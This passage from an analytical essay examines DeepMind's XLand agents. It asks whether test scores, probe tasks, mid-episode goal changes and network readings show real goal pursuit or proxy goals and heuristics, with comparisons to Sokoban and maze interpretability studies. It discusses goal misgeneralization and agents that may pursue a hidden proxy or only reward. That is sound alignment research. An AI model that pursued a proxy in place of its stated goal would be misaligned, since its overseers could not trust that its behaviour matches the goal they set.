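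The judgement that the tasks are impossible came after the agents had failed them and rests on analysis of the tasks rather than trials with human players. It is plausible, since a co-player that does nothing will not pick up a cube. But whether such a task is impossible depends on the co-player. DeepMind also designed tasks in which the co-player follows the agent, so the agent could lead it to the right floor, and the agent still earned no reward.

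The team built a separate set of 42 test tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the generator would normally produce. The final agent's average return on this set was 585. Since no policy can earn more than 900, it achieved at least 585/900 = 65% of the best possible average. It earned some reward in 36 of the 42 tasks, and if the other six count as zero, its average in those 36 was about 680. The abstract's claim that the agent scores in every humanly solvable evaluation level holds for the generated test set but not for the hand-built one. After further training, the agent solved one of the six tasks it had failed.

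The agent's normalised scores were highest in competitive games, games with many predicates, and games where several predicates had to change before the agent received any reward. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as the greatest improvement, relative to the reference agents, in the most challenging parts of the game space. Some of those reference agents had trained only on simpler games and may have been poor at complicated ones, so a high normalised score in a complicated game can come from a strong agent, a weak reference or both.

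### Fine-tuning on selected tasks

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing network on a new task. Stooke and colleagues picked a number of the hand-built tasks and trained the final agent on each for another 100 million steps, which took about 30 minutes. They used none of the machinery for filtering tasks or evolving settings. For comparison, they gave new networks the same 100 million steps from scratch. As a share of the upper bound of 900, the results were:

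| Agent | Average return |
|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on the task | 9% |
| Final XLand agent, zero-shot | 39% |
| Final XLand agent, fine-tuned | 77% |

The networks that started from scratch never earned any reward in most of the tasks.

The 39% is lower than the 65% above because it is an average over only the selected tasks, which must have been harder for the agent than the rest, while the 65% is an average over all 42. Both figures describe the same agent without further training, and both are percentages of 900. If twelve tasks were selected, for instance, averages of 351 on those and 679 on the other thirty would give 585 overall, or 65% of 900. Both percentages understate how close the agent came to the best possible score, because even a perfect agent needs time to reach an object before the reward starts.

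The selection affects how the gain should be interpreted. The paper reports an average improvement of 340%, although going from 39% to 77% only about doubles the return. Presumably the team averaged the percentage improvements on individual tasks. If one task goes from 10 to 100 and another from 600 to 700, the average improvement is 458%, while the total return rises by 31%. Across the whole hand-built set, an agent that already earns 65% of the upper bound could raise its return by at most 54%.

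Even so, the comparison with training from scratch is good evidence that the agent had learned skills that transfer. In one of the tasks with a co-player that follows the agent, fine-tuning took the agent from no reward to consistently leading the co-player to the target floor. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it does well after a little tuning, so by their definition the agent may already have had the ability without using it for the stated goal. It is debatable whether 100 million steps is "a little". That is 0.05% of the final generation's training, but also about 111,000 episodes, or five months of play in real time. Goal misgeneralization would also require the agent's original behaviour to be consistent with some other goal, which fine-tuning doesn't test.

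### What a high score rules out

Participation is a very lenient measure, because an agent needs a reward on only one of 900 steps, or about an eighth of a second. An agent that happens to pass the purple sphere on its way somewhere else counts as having participated in "be near the purple sphere".

DeepMind's second generation of agents shows how lenient participation and median scores are. These agents trained with self reward-play, which gave them no incentive to keep a goal fulfilled, but the best of them still participated in 91% of the test tasks and had a median normalised score of 79%. An agent that flips its goal on and off can spend about half its time in a rewarding state, which is enough to score well relative to imperfect reference agents. Only the 10th percentile score, 23%, clearly shows a problem, so the final agent's 82% at that percentile is the most informative headline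 figure.

That figure does rule out crude alternatives to goal pursuit. An agent that always went upstairs, or always approached purple things, would fail in far more than a tenth of the games, so the final agent's behavior depends heavily on the stated goal.

Heuristics that use the goal as an input are much harder to exclude. One such rule is "bring together the two things named in the predicate, and pick one up if you can". An agent following it would walk to the purple sphere, carry the yellow cube to the black pyramid, or take a sphere to the orange floor. Of the 212 predicates in the grammar, 168 do not involve the opponent, and the rule would fulfil nearly all of them, because two objects side by side can usually also "see" each other. With a second rule for negated predicates, such as "keep away from what the goal forbids", the agent would cover a large part of the goal space without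 any general ability to work out how to achieve a goal.

An agent pursuing a proxy would do badly in some test games, such as those where the goal is to see an object without being near it. But the published scores combine all games, so they don't show how the agent did in those. If the proxy conflicted with the stated goal in 4% of games, the agent could still have perfect scores from the 5th percentile upwards. It could also reach full participation if it got one rewarded step in each of the remaining games, which could happen while it pursued the proxy. Separating the three hypotheses would require choosing the tasks that distinguish them in advance and reporting those scores separately.

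### The debate in 2021

The results drew attention among people who study the risks of advanced AI. In *DeepMind*, a post that shared the announcement on the online forum LessWrong, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo at first called it a "somewhat big deal". After reading the paper, he compared the agents to GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He considered them a proof of concept for goal-directed general AI. By "general" he meant that they could act in a wide range of situations, however badly. He did not think they were any good yet, but he expected that two more papers and a few orders of magnitude more computing power would produce the equivalent of GPT-3.

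Rohin Shah, later the first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, was more reserved in the Alignment Newsletter. He found the work impressive and thought the same techniques might produce economically useful agents in more realistic domains, but he expected his readers to overestimate it and conclude that agents could now do "general planning". He supported his rule of thumb about diversity with an earlier hide-and-seek project, whose worlds varied far less and whose objectives didn't vary at all. Its agents could not be fine-tuned quickly. One reader agreed with Shah but added that getting one agent to play ten games had been an achievement a few years earlier, so a few million related games was a big step up, though still a long way from general problem-solving.

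Other readers argued that because the laws of physics were the same in training and test, the agents were general only across geometries and formal goal descriptions, and the language of those descriptions was narrow. In some tasks, the agent also seemed to try vaguely relevant things until one worked. It could recognise success, which is easier, but was less able to plan for it.

Kokotajlo replied that humans and their ancestors also evolved under a single set of physical laws, and that an AI would not need to discover new ones to be dangerous. As for the goal language, he offered to bet that networks ten times larger, trained ten times as long on goals with words like "all" and "some", would do reasonably well. He conceded that the agents seemed to follow fairly simple general strategies, but thought they were on a path to something smarter. The critic answered that the work was novel only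 because its agents handled new tasks, so it mattered what was new in those tasks, and the physics was not. People do learn a great deal of physics that evolution did not give them, as a Bronze Age blacksmith did about metals. The critic was tempted by the bet but saw no good way to settle it unless DeepMind ran that experiment.

The critic is right that a test with constant physics provides no evidence about how agents cope with new physics. But Kokotajlo's claim was mostly a forecast about larger successors, which the scores of these agents could neither confirm nor refute. In his newsletter Import AI (2021), Jack Clark described XLand as a bounded universe in which agents may have begun to get a sense of how to get things done, and called it an open question where their general behaviours would reach their limit.

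One reader defended the trial-and-error behaviour, arguing that it is less simple than it sounds. The agent has to move the right objects around, do so when it has no better idea, and stop as soon as something works. The reader thought that deep learning agents rarely acquire such a strategy, and expected fine-tuning to carry it over to other physical environments. Shah had predicted that it would not. DeepMind's fine-tuning study could not show who was right because all of its tasks were in XLand.

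Most of this exchange was about how capable the agents were, but one reader suspected that they used the stated goal only as information about how to earn reward. The test scores can't confirm or refute this, because reward and the stated goal always coincide in XLand. An agent that wanted reward would have reason to take the same actions as one that wanted to fulfil the stated goal.

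## Behaviour on hand-designed XLand probe tasks

Scores that combine thousands of tasks don't show how the agent earned its reward in any one of them. The 42 hand-built tasks are more useful for this, because each poses a challenge that a person can understand. For most of them, Stooke and colleagues reported only whether the agent ever reached a rewarding state. For about a dozen, they also described what the agent did, in several cases comparing the final agents of the fourth and fifth generations. These descriptions use words like "often" and "usually" and give no counts.

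### Competitive games

In XLand's version of capture the flag, each player has a cube and a home floor, and earns a reward while both cubes touch their own home floor. The fourth-generation agent could find and take the opponent's cube but often got lost on the way back. Its opponent also often tagged it, which sent it back to its starting point. The fifth-generation agent usually brought the cube home.

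An agent pursuing the stated goal would do this, but so would one following the heuristic "carry the objects in the goal to the floor in the goal". If players start on their home floor, an agent with the proxy goal "collect cubes where I started" would also do it. Making each player score on its opponent's floor would distinguish the proxy goal from the stated goal, but it wouldn't distinguish the heuristic, which works for any floor.

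In hide and seek, the fourth-generation hider moved erratically, which made it hard to keep in view. The fifth-generation hider moved away from the seeker, often up a ramp and to the far side of a platform, so that the seeker had to go around. As a seeker, the fourth-generation agent searched for the hider and then stood still, even when the hider was about to move out of sight. The fifth-generation seeker kept following until it was right beside the hider, and rarely lost sight of it.

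Following the opponent closely helps an agent keep it in sight, but an agent with the proxy goal "be beside the opponent" would also follow it. Training gave agents little reason to drop this proxy, because XLand has no predicate for two players being near each other, so no goal required a seeker to keep its distance. A probe could distinguish the two goals by putting the opponent on a distant tower in plain view, with the only path to the tower running behind a wall. An agent that wants to see the opponent should stay where it is, while one that wants to be beside it should set off.

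Another game is modelled on rock-paper-scissors. Each player earns a reward for holding a sphere unless the opponent holds the same colour or the one that beats it. Purple beats yellow, black beats purple and yellow beats black. In one version, the opponent goes only for the yellow sphere. The fourth-generation agent picked up a sphere at random and earned nothing when it had the black one. The fifth-generation agent stole the yellow sphere and kept it while the opponent tried to get it back.

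Stealing the yellow sphere fulfils the goal, but the purple sphere would have earned the same reward without a fight, and neither agent specifically sought it. An agent that compared its options carefully should have preferred the purple sphere, so the theft looks more like a habit of going after whatever the other player has.

Stooke and colleagues report two general habits consistent with this. Agents sought out the other player to see what it was doing, whatever the goal. They also tagged the other player when it was holding an object relevant to their own goal, whatever that player intended. For example, both players might have the goal "the yellow sphere is near the yellow pyramid", with the other player already carrying the sphere to the pyramid. Tagging that player sends it back to its starting point, which delays the reward for both.

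This is some of the best evidence for the heuristics hypothesis, because the situation triggers the behaviour even where it doesn't help. It isn't conclusive, because tagging first may have been a sensible bet. Agents can't see the other player's goal, and from the third generation on they trained in increasingly competitive games, where a player holding the relevant object was probably a rival. That explanation would be much less plausible if the agent still tagged a co-player after watching that player deliver the sphere to the right place several times.

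### The same layout with a different goal

Two of the probes share a layout and differ only in the goal. At the start, the agent sees a yellow cube on the left and a black cube on the right. It then has to choose a path, and either path hides both cubes from view. The target is the black cube in one task and the yellow cube in the other, and the agent earned a reward in both. No policy that ignores the goal could reliably do that. The agent also seems to have remembered where the target was, although if the layout allows turning back, an agent that took the wrong path first could pass too. The heuristic "go to the object in the goal" would be enough for both tasks.

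In the task Stay Where You Spawn, the agent earns a reward for as long as it stays in its initial position. The task could test whether the agent tends to explore even when its goal is already met. But the published result is only that the agent earned some reward, which it would have done even if it had left immediately. The number of steps it stayed would have been much more informative.

Other tasks vary how the agent can reach a target. The agent found a cube in a complex world, but earned no reward when the cube was visible from the start and no direct route led to it. An agent that simply walks towards a visible target would fail in this way. However, the agent earned a reward in a similar task where the target was a floor, so it did not fail every task that required a detour.

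The agent could also change its approach partway through an episode. In one case, its goal had three options, and it had picked up a black pyramid to take to an orange floor. About two and a half seconds into the episode, it saw a yellow sphere that had been behind it and put the pyramid next to the sphere instead, which fulfilled a different option. A fixed plan would not produce this switch, but it could come from a rule such as "take the easiest option in view", and the GOAT module is designed to compare options.

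### Trial and error

In Stop Rolling, a purple sphere starts at the top of a slope. The agent earns a reward while the sphere is neither touching the floor at the bottom nor held by the agent. The fourth-generation agent lifted and dropped the sphere, earning a reward for the brief moments it was falling. The fifth-generation agent threw the sphere up the slope and used its body to block the way down. It often pinned the sphere against a wall and then collected a reward at every step for the rest of the episode without moving.

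The difference in reward is large. If gravity in XLand is like Earth's, a fall from 1.5 metres lasts about half a second, or four steps, whereas the agent earns a reward of 7.5 per second while a sphere is pinned.

The stated goal holds while the sphere is in the air, so the older agent's trick isn't goal misgeneralization with respect to that goal. The task's name suggests that its designers wanted the sphere to stay on the slope, but the goal doesn't require that. The simplest explanation is that the older agent didn't know how to pin the sphere. It may instead have been pursuing a proxy, making the goal true again and again, which self reward-play had taught the first two generations. One could check by starting an episode with the sphere already pinned between the agent and the wall. An agent that merely lacked the skill should leave it there, while an agent with the proxy goal should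 pick it up and drop it.

The three-cube puzzle requires more precision. The agent is in a large open room with a black, a purple and a yellow cube. It must get the black and yellow cubes near the purple one but not near each other. "Near" means at most a metre apart, so a row with the purple cube in the middle works. For example, if half-metre cubes have 0.4-metre gaps between them, the outer two are 1.3 metres apart.

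Only one of the eight true/false combinations of these three predicates fulfils the goal, and a far smaller share of physical arrangements do. The agent began by bringing the cubes together. After about ten seconds, it looked at the result, saw that the black and yellow cubes were too close, and started moving them around. It repeated this until, at around 50 seconds, it found a working arrangement by chance. It looked again and stopped, so it could collect a reward for at most 70 of the 120 seconds.

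An agent that ignored the negated part of the goal would have had no reason to continue after ten seconds. The behaviour does fit the rule "move the objects in the goal around until the goal holds, then stop". This rule is a heuristic because the agent needs no idea of which arrangement will work. In effect, it tries out arrangements in the room instead of in a model of the room. But the stopping condition is the stated goal itself, so the rule would work for almost any goal about movable objects, which is close to what the goal-pursuit hypothesis predicts.

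The agent stopped at the right moment, which suggests that it recognised the solution from what it saw. But Stooke and colleagues note that its internal estimate of future reward still didn't look like that of an agent that had succeeded. In a single episode, it may also have stopped by chance. It would be more convincing if, over many episodes, the agent regularly broke up wrong arrangements and left correct ones alone.

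### The improvised ramp

The best-known probe puts a purple pyramid on an upper floor with no ramp leading to it, and gives the agent the goal of being near the pyramid. No training world contained this problem. The agent first moved around the base of the upper floor, as if looking for a ramp, and then started throwing objects about. Around five seconds into the episode, a slab landed partly on the upper floor. The agent froze the slab in place with its gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

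The agent may not have built the ramp on purpose. Stooke and colleagues suggest that it may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden underneath, or that it has a general habit of moving objects around when it doesn't know what to do. Its estimate of future reward also rose sharply only once the slab was in place and the pyramid was in view, which fits recognising a lucky result better than carrying out a plan.

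Freezing the slab is the strongest sign of purpose. The gadget works for only five seconds, and the agent used it on the right object at the right time. No goal in XLand mentions a slab, so the agent can't have been handling this one because its goal mentioned it. But if agents often freeze objects they have just thrown, this too could have been luck.

Daniel Kokotajlo found the ramp more impressive than any of the other results, but wasn't sure whether it was real or cherry-picked. In *Did they or didn't they learn tool use*, a question on LessWrong, he noted that the published videos show agents reaching otherwise inaccessible areas several times. Yet the paper's list of probes shows that the agent never earned any reward on Tool Use Climb 1, a task in which it has to use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. Kokotajlo wondered whether the list had a typo, since a chart in the announcement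 seemed to show a reward for "tool use".

A reader replied with a passage from the paper about failures in tasks that require several ramps, and guessed that the agent sometimes manages one ramp but not more. Kokotajlo thanked the reader for catching what he had missed. The guess may well be right, but the description of Tool Use Climb 1 mentions only one higher floor. The chart could also refer to another task. Of the three tool-use tasks on the list, the agent earned a reward only in Tool Use Gap 1, where it has to reach an object despite a gap in the floor.

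Even if the reader was right about how often the agent succeeds, that wouldn't explain why it does. The videos don't explain it either, because they are a selection. DeepMind's three clips show agents reaching the pyramid in different ways, so success is possible and didn't depend on one particular sequence of events. But if random throwing worked in only 1% of episodes, 500 episodes would still be expected to produce five such clips, and viewers would never see the other 495 episodes. DeepMind says such behaviours "often appear to be accidental" and yet occur consistently, but it's hard to know what "consistently" means without the number of attempts.

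A fairly simple comparison could settle most of the dispute. The agent would be stuck in the same room with the same loose objects in both conditions, but the target would be either on the upper floor, where a ramp helps, or behind a high wall elsewhere, where a ramp to the upper floor is useless. Suppose that when the target is on the upper floor, a slab ends up leaning against that floor and frozen in 30 of 100 episodes. If the same thing happens in 28 of 100 episodes when the target is behind the wall, the agent is throwing things about until something works. If it happens in only 3, the agent is aiming for a ramp.

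It would also help to see which objects the agent chooses. If spheres are close and the only slab is far away, an agent that is trying to build a ramp should fetch the slab. Another option is to make the agent solve the problem twice. Once it has reached the pyramid, a co-player could tag both the agent and the slab, which would send them back to where they started. An agent that succeeded by throwing objects and getting lucky should take about as long the second time. An agent that understood the solution should be faster, if it remembers it.

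### Chasms, several floors and a follower

Trial and error works well only while mistakes can be undone. In the gap tasks, the target lies across a chasm that the agent can't climb out of, and the agent has to build a ramp to cross. Stooke and colleagues report that their agents fell in and stayed there. With the wider of two gaps, the agent never earned a reward. The researchers suggest that the agents act as if they can't get trapped because there was always a way out in training.

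Such an assumption could mean two things. The agent might pursue its goal with a false belief about the world, like a person who has never seen quicksand, or it might have no belief about traps and simply move towards the target. It would fall in either case, so the fall doesn't show which explanation is right. The fall is also little evidence about proxies, since an agent that wanted something else on the far side would fall in too.

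A further test could let the agent make the same mistake repeatedly. A co-player could wait by the chasm and tag the agent whenever it fell in, returning it to its starting point. An agent with a false belief might learn to avoid the edge after a fall or two, while an agent that just heads for the target would keep falling. But repeated falls wouldn't prove that the agent lacks goals. Training never gave it a reason to learn from being trapped, so it might be unable to correct this particular belief.

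The agent also failed when the target was several floors up and it had to build a ramp to each floor. We'd expect this if the single ramps were luck. If random throwing produces a usable ramp 30% of the time, it produces three in a row only 2.7% of the time, even if the agent doesn't run out of time. An agent that understood what the first ramp was for should have had a better chance of building the second. But the later ramps may also be harder to build, because the agent needs suitable objects on each new floor, so the failure is only weak evidence that the single ramps were luck.

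The remaining failures all involve moving another player. In two tasks, the agent had to lead a co-player to a certain floor. The co-player follows the agent, so the agent only had to walk there itself, but it failed both tasks. It also failed Sheep Herder, where it had to make the other player stand near a set of objects.

Stooke and colleagues explain that the agent can't see that the co-player's goal is to stay near it. It would have to learn this by experimenting with how the co-player reacts, which it doesn't do. With cubes, the agent tried one arrangement after another. If it had a general strategy of trying things until its goal holds, we'd expect it to try things with players too. Instead, its experimentation seems to be a heuristic tied to objects it can pick up.

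### Matches between checkpoints

Stooke and colleagues also studied how the final generation's behaviour towards other players changed during training. They saved 13 checkpoints of the agent, one every 10 billion steps, and had each play itself and every other checkpoint, for 13² = 169 pairings. The checkpoints had never trained against one another. In hide and seek and a version of the game of Chicken, each pairing played once in each of 1,000 worlds. According to the paper's main text, a third game, about avoiding conflict, also used 1,000 worlds, but according to the appendix, all 1,000 episodes per pairing took place in one world.

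In hide and seek, later checkpoints were better in both roles, but the roles improved in turn. Hiders got better for a while, during which early seekers did as well as later ones, and then the seekers caught up. This happened several times. Since hide and seek wasn't part of training, the agents must have learned these skills in other games. This is good evidence of transfer, but agents that pursue goals and agents that collect useful heuristics could both improve this way.

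In the conflict game, one player has to put either the purple or the yellow sphere on the orange floor. The other has to put the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres are equally far away, so the first player can avoid competing for the yellow sphere by choosing purple. When checkpoints played against copies of themselves, later ones avoided the conflict more often, although this didn't clearly earn them more reward. Early checkpoints, which didn't avoid the conflict, did worse and worse against later opponents.

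According to Stooke and colleagues, avoiding conflict is the only reason to choose the purple sphere. But if every episode took place in the same world, a growing preference for purple objects, or for that side of the room, would give the same result. Swapping the two spheres or using a co-player that does nothing would test this. The result is also hard to reconcile with the rock-paper-scissors game, where the final agent fought over the yellow sphere although the purple one would have earned it a reward.

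Chicken is a game in which each player does best by being aggressive while the other gives way, but both lose if neither does. In the XLand version, "cooperating" means fulfilling an option that requires the other player to see the yellow pyramid. "Dominating" means seeing the pyramid oneself while the other player doesn't. Both also involve conditions on other objects. The intended payoffs, with the agent's first, are:

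| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Agent dominates | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The 2 is the number of options a dominating player can fulfil. The reward never exceeds 1 per step, so dominating a cooperative player doesn't double it, though having two ways to earn it may make it easier to get. An agent that cares only about its stated goal therefore has less reason to dominate than a player of ordinary Chicken.

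Later checkpoints cooperated more when they played against copies of themselves, and dominated more when they played against very early checkpoints. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation requires two capable players. A simpler explanation may be that the agent always walks to the yellow pyramid and looks at it, whoever its co-player is. If a skilled co-player does the same, both players see the pyramid, as cooperation requires. If the co-player is an early checkpoint that never finds the pyramid, only the agent sees it, as domination requires. Pairing the agent with a skilled co-player whose own goal keeps it away from the pyramid would show whether the agent responds to the other player's ability or just looks at the pyramid.

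## Changing the goal mid-episode and reading the XLand network

The two cube probes gave the agent different goals in separate episodes. In a harder test, Stooke and colleagues changed the goal while the agent was playing, which never happened in training.

### A new goal after one minute

The researchers took 500 test-set games in which the agent's goal is a single predicate, such as "be near the black cube", and used co-players that do nothing. They extended the episodes from 900 steps to 1,350. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, or one minute, and a different goal for the remaining 900. Only those 900 steps counted towards its score. In the comparison condition, the researchers wiped the agent's memory when the goal changed, as if a new episode had begun. The agent's normalised score was almost exactly the same in both conditions.

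Changing the goal mid-episode gives the most direct evidence that the stated goal steers the agent, because only the goal input differs at the moment of the change. The world, the objects and the network's weights stay the same. Suppose the agent is standing beside the purple sphere when its goal becomes "be near the black cube". An agent that was drawn to purple things, or that had settled on its first goal, would stay where it is. Across hundreds of such games, neither could match the score of an agent starting afresh.

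The only other reference point in the experiment is an agent that acts at random. Scoring an agent that kept its old goal would also have been useful, because some goals come true without any effort. "Don't be near the purple sphere", for instance, holds most of the time whatever the agent does. *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Its policies steer a robot through a U-shaped maze using a direction that another part of the system supplies. The robot succeeded in 45.8% of runs with the correct direction and 0.2% with the direction reversed. Supplying the direction for a different goal also reduced success substantially. In a second task, pushing a puck, reversing the direction cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still touched the puck often but rarely pushed it to the right place.

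It's a little surprising that the XLand agent did no better with its memory intact. In the first minute it must often have passed the object it would need next, and remembering where that object was should have saved time. This may be because training adjusted the weights using stretches of only 80 steps, about 11 seconds, which makes it hard to learn to remember things for longer. Or the agent may have remembered where the object was, but memory left over from the first goal slowed it down by as much time as it saved.

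The network's design also made a smooth switch likely. The agent's memory never receives the goal, and the GOAT module receives the goal but has no memory. Once the input changes, the only traces of the old goal are in what the agent has recently seen and done. Such an agent could hardly read its goal once and stick to it. Stooke and colleagues suggest that this separation may be why the agent copes so well with a new goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the goal input controls behaviour, but weak evidence that training on diverse tasks taught the agent to keep consulting its goal.

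It also doesn't show that the agent pursues exactly the goal it is given. An agent that always walks up to and faces the object in its goal would switch promptly from the sphere to the cube. A goal that exposes this proxy, such as seeing the sphere without being near it, takes two predicates, so it couldn't appear among these 500 games. The co-players were also idle, so nobody contested an object, and the researchers didn't choose the new goals to conflict with any particular proxy.

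### Changing course for a yellow sphere

The agent also changed course in an episode described in the previous section, although its goal stayed fixed. The goal had three options. The agent was about to take a black pyramid to an orange floor, which was option 3, but instead put the pyramid next to a yellow sphere, which was option 1.

Stooke and colleagues plotted GOAT's value estimates during this episode. At first, the estimate for the whole goal was closest to the one for option 3. When the agent glimpsed the sphere, the estimate for option 1 rose sharply, and the estimate for the whole goal increased with it.

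As an invented example of how this changes the agent's behaviour, suppose the estimates are 0.5 for the whole goal and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 for options 1, 2 and 3. GOAT's weighting then gives the whole goal and option 3 about 48% each, and option 1 gets 2%. If the glimpse of the sphere raises the estimates for option 1 and the whole goal to 0.8, they get about 49% each, and option 3 drops to 2%.

The paper describes the episode as hinting at intentional decisions about which option to pursue, but the designers built in the separate estimates and the rule that favours the highest one. The network had to learn that seeing a yellow sphere while holding a black pyramid signals an early reward under this goal. It might have learned this by working out what would happen next, or by associating high reward with having both of an option's objects close by.

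Researchers could at least check whether the estimate depends on the goal. Because the memory doesn't contain the goal, they can take the same moment, feed GOAT a different goal and read off the new estimates without replaying the episode. If seeing a yellow sphere also raised the estimate for "hold the purple cube", the network would merely be raising its estimates for yellow spheres regardless of the goal.

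### Value consistency

Stooke and colleagues also measured how often the trained network's estimates obey the rule that a whole goal is worth at least as much as any of its options:

$$\Pr\big[\hat v^{[0]}_t \ge \max_{i>0} \hat v^{[i]}_t\big] \approx 0.9$$

Here $\hat v^{[0]}_t$ is the estimate for the whole goal at step $t$, and $\hat v^{[i]}_t$ is the estimate for option $i$. The 90% figure is an average over only the goals with two or three options, because a goal with one option satisfies the rule trivially.

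The network evaluates an option with the same weights it would use if that option were its entire goal. The figure therefore compares the network's estimates for related goals, which are mostly consistent. However, the additional training losses described earlier push the estimates towards this rule, so the 90% mainly measures how well those losses worked. The remaining 10% needn't all be errors, because the rule is guaranteed to hold only for an optimal agent. An imperfect agent might earn more with fewer options to distract it.

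### Fitting a map to the network's activity

To find out what else the network represents, Stooke and colleagues recorded its activity while the agent played test tasks. They did this for three parts of the network: the memory, the encoding of the goal, and the output of GOAT. At each moment, the activity of one part is a long list of numbers. To make the lists easier to compare, they fitted a Kohonen map to each part. This is a sheet of points, here 900 arranged in a disc, each with its own list of numbers. Fitting works as follows:

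1. Take a recorded list and find the point whose own list is closest to it.
2. Move that point's numbers a little towards the recorded ones.
3. Move the numbers of its neighbours on the sheet too, but less.
4. Repeat with other recorded lists.

Nearby points on the sheet come to represent similar activity. The data came from 30,000 episodes according to the paper's main text, but from 3,000 according to the appendix, with 60 moments from each, or 180,000 in total.

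The researchers then checked properties such as "the agent is holding an object". For each point on the map, they computed how often the property was true among the moments that belong to that point. If the share is above some threshold, one guesses that the property holds. The score for these guesses is balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on moments where the property is true and on moments where it is false:

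$$\text{BAC} = \tfrac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are correct guesses of "true" and "false", and $FP$ and $FN$ are wrong guesses of each. A part of the network counts as representing a property if balanced accuracy with the best threshold reaches 0.8.

Suppose the agent is in a rewarding state in 100 out of 1,000 moments. Always guessing "not rewarding" would be right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 0.5. A map that correctly classifies 85 of the 100 rewarding moments and 720 of the other 900 has a balanced accuracy of (0.85 + 0.80)/2 = 0.825, so it passes. But it also labels 180 unrewarding moments as rewarding, so only about a third of its "rewarding" labels are correct. Passing the threshold means that the network's activity carries a good deal of information about a property, but not that it reliably indicates at every moment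 whether the property holds.

### What the network represents

The most interesting result is that the network represents whether the agent is in a rewarding state, even though reward is not among the agent's inputs. An agent needs this information to pursue its stated goal, and some trained agents lack information that their intended goal requires. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied agents in CoinRun, a platform game in which the intended goal is to reach a coin. Their results suggest that the agents' internal states don't represent the coin at all.

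XLand's designers helped with this by training the network to predict which of its goal's predicates were true. Given accurate predictions and the goal, working out the reward takes only a simple logical step. The reading also doesn't show which goal the network represents. If the network tracked the proxy "the objects in my goal are close together", that proxy would coincide with the stated goal often enough that the map might still pass. Computing balanced accuracy only for moments when the two differ would test this.

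The network seems to hold less information about the options the agent isn't pursuing. Stooke and colleagues could use the maps to identify moments when the agent was in a rewarding state and had correctly predicted every predicate in the fulfilled option, but not moments when its predictions for the entire goal were correct. They conclude that the agent has a good but focused understanding of the world and attends mainly to the option it is following.

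That would make sense for an agent with limited capacity, but the evidence is indirect. The test measures whether the network's activity reveals that all of its predictions are right, not whether the network represents each predicate. A network could represent the state of every predicate without any sign of how reliable that information is. A more direct test would compare the accuracy of its predictions for the current option with their accuracy for the others.

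Another result shows how easily a reading can mislead. The goal encoding revealed whether the agent was one predicate away from a reward or several. That part of the network receives the goal but no information about the world, so it can't track how many predicates are currently false. The map probably picked up a correlation with the goal, because complicated goals tend to have more predicates missing. If every option has a single predicate, for example, the agent can never be more than one away.

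The paper also reports that the memory and GOAT's output both represent how far the episode has progressed and whether the agent is holding something. The number of options can be read from the goal encoding but no longer from GOAT's output. The researchers infer that information that reaches GOAT's output is probably useful for choosing actions. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the network's activity.

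A useful test would be to repeat these readings and the goal change on an agent without GOAT. The ablation described earlier suggests that such an agent can still fulfil many stated goals without evaluating them option by option. If its simpler network also switched goals smoothly and represented rewarding states, training on varied tasks would explain more of these results.

### Readable is not the same as used

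A network may contain information that has no effect on what it does. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) stress that showing a network uses some information requires changing the activity that carries it and seeing whether behaviour changes to match. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable.

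They trained probes, simple models that predict a property from the network's activity, and then edited the activity to change what the probes read:

| What the probe reads | Accuracy (F1 score) | Edits that changed the action accordingly |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86% | 49% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72% | 7% |
| Next box to be moved | 74% | 6% |
| Next target to be filled | 54% | 5% |

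The next box is easier to read from the network's activity than the agent's direction is, but editing either one rarely affects what the agent does. From reading alone, the researchers might have concluded that the agent first picks a box and then moves it. Still, a failed edit doesn't prove that the network ignores the information. The researchers changed the activity only at the current square, and other squares may still have carried the original plan.

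Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, redirected a similar agent for whole episodes. In their levels, the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. They edited its activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as part of the plan. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited. When the choice was where to push a box, 56% to 81% of edits worked. Edits of the same size in random directions also worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, so these success rates need to be compared with that baseline.

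Later work traced the plan to individual channels, which are layers of activity laid out like the game board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found 59 channels that store the planned paths. Erasing what these channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. The network extends paths from the boxes and the targets until they meet, and it drops paths that run into obstacles.

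The agent's preference for short paths is a side effect of how it plans, at least in these channels. The strength of a planned path doesn't depend on its length. The agent usually takes the shorter of two paths because that path's two ends meet first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one. Behaviour alone would suggest that the agent cares about saving steps, since it lost 0.1 points for each one in training.

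The Sokoban results also make it harder to separate goal pursuit from heuristics. The 2025 study calls the network a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal. The 2024 study found no sign that the network compares the values of several complete plans, though with low confidence. The network clearly plans, but it uses local rules that extend and prune paths.

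Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the goal inside the network of one of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner. About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at the fork between cheese and corner changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. These channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the information they carry about the cheese's position.

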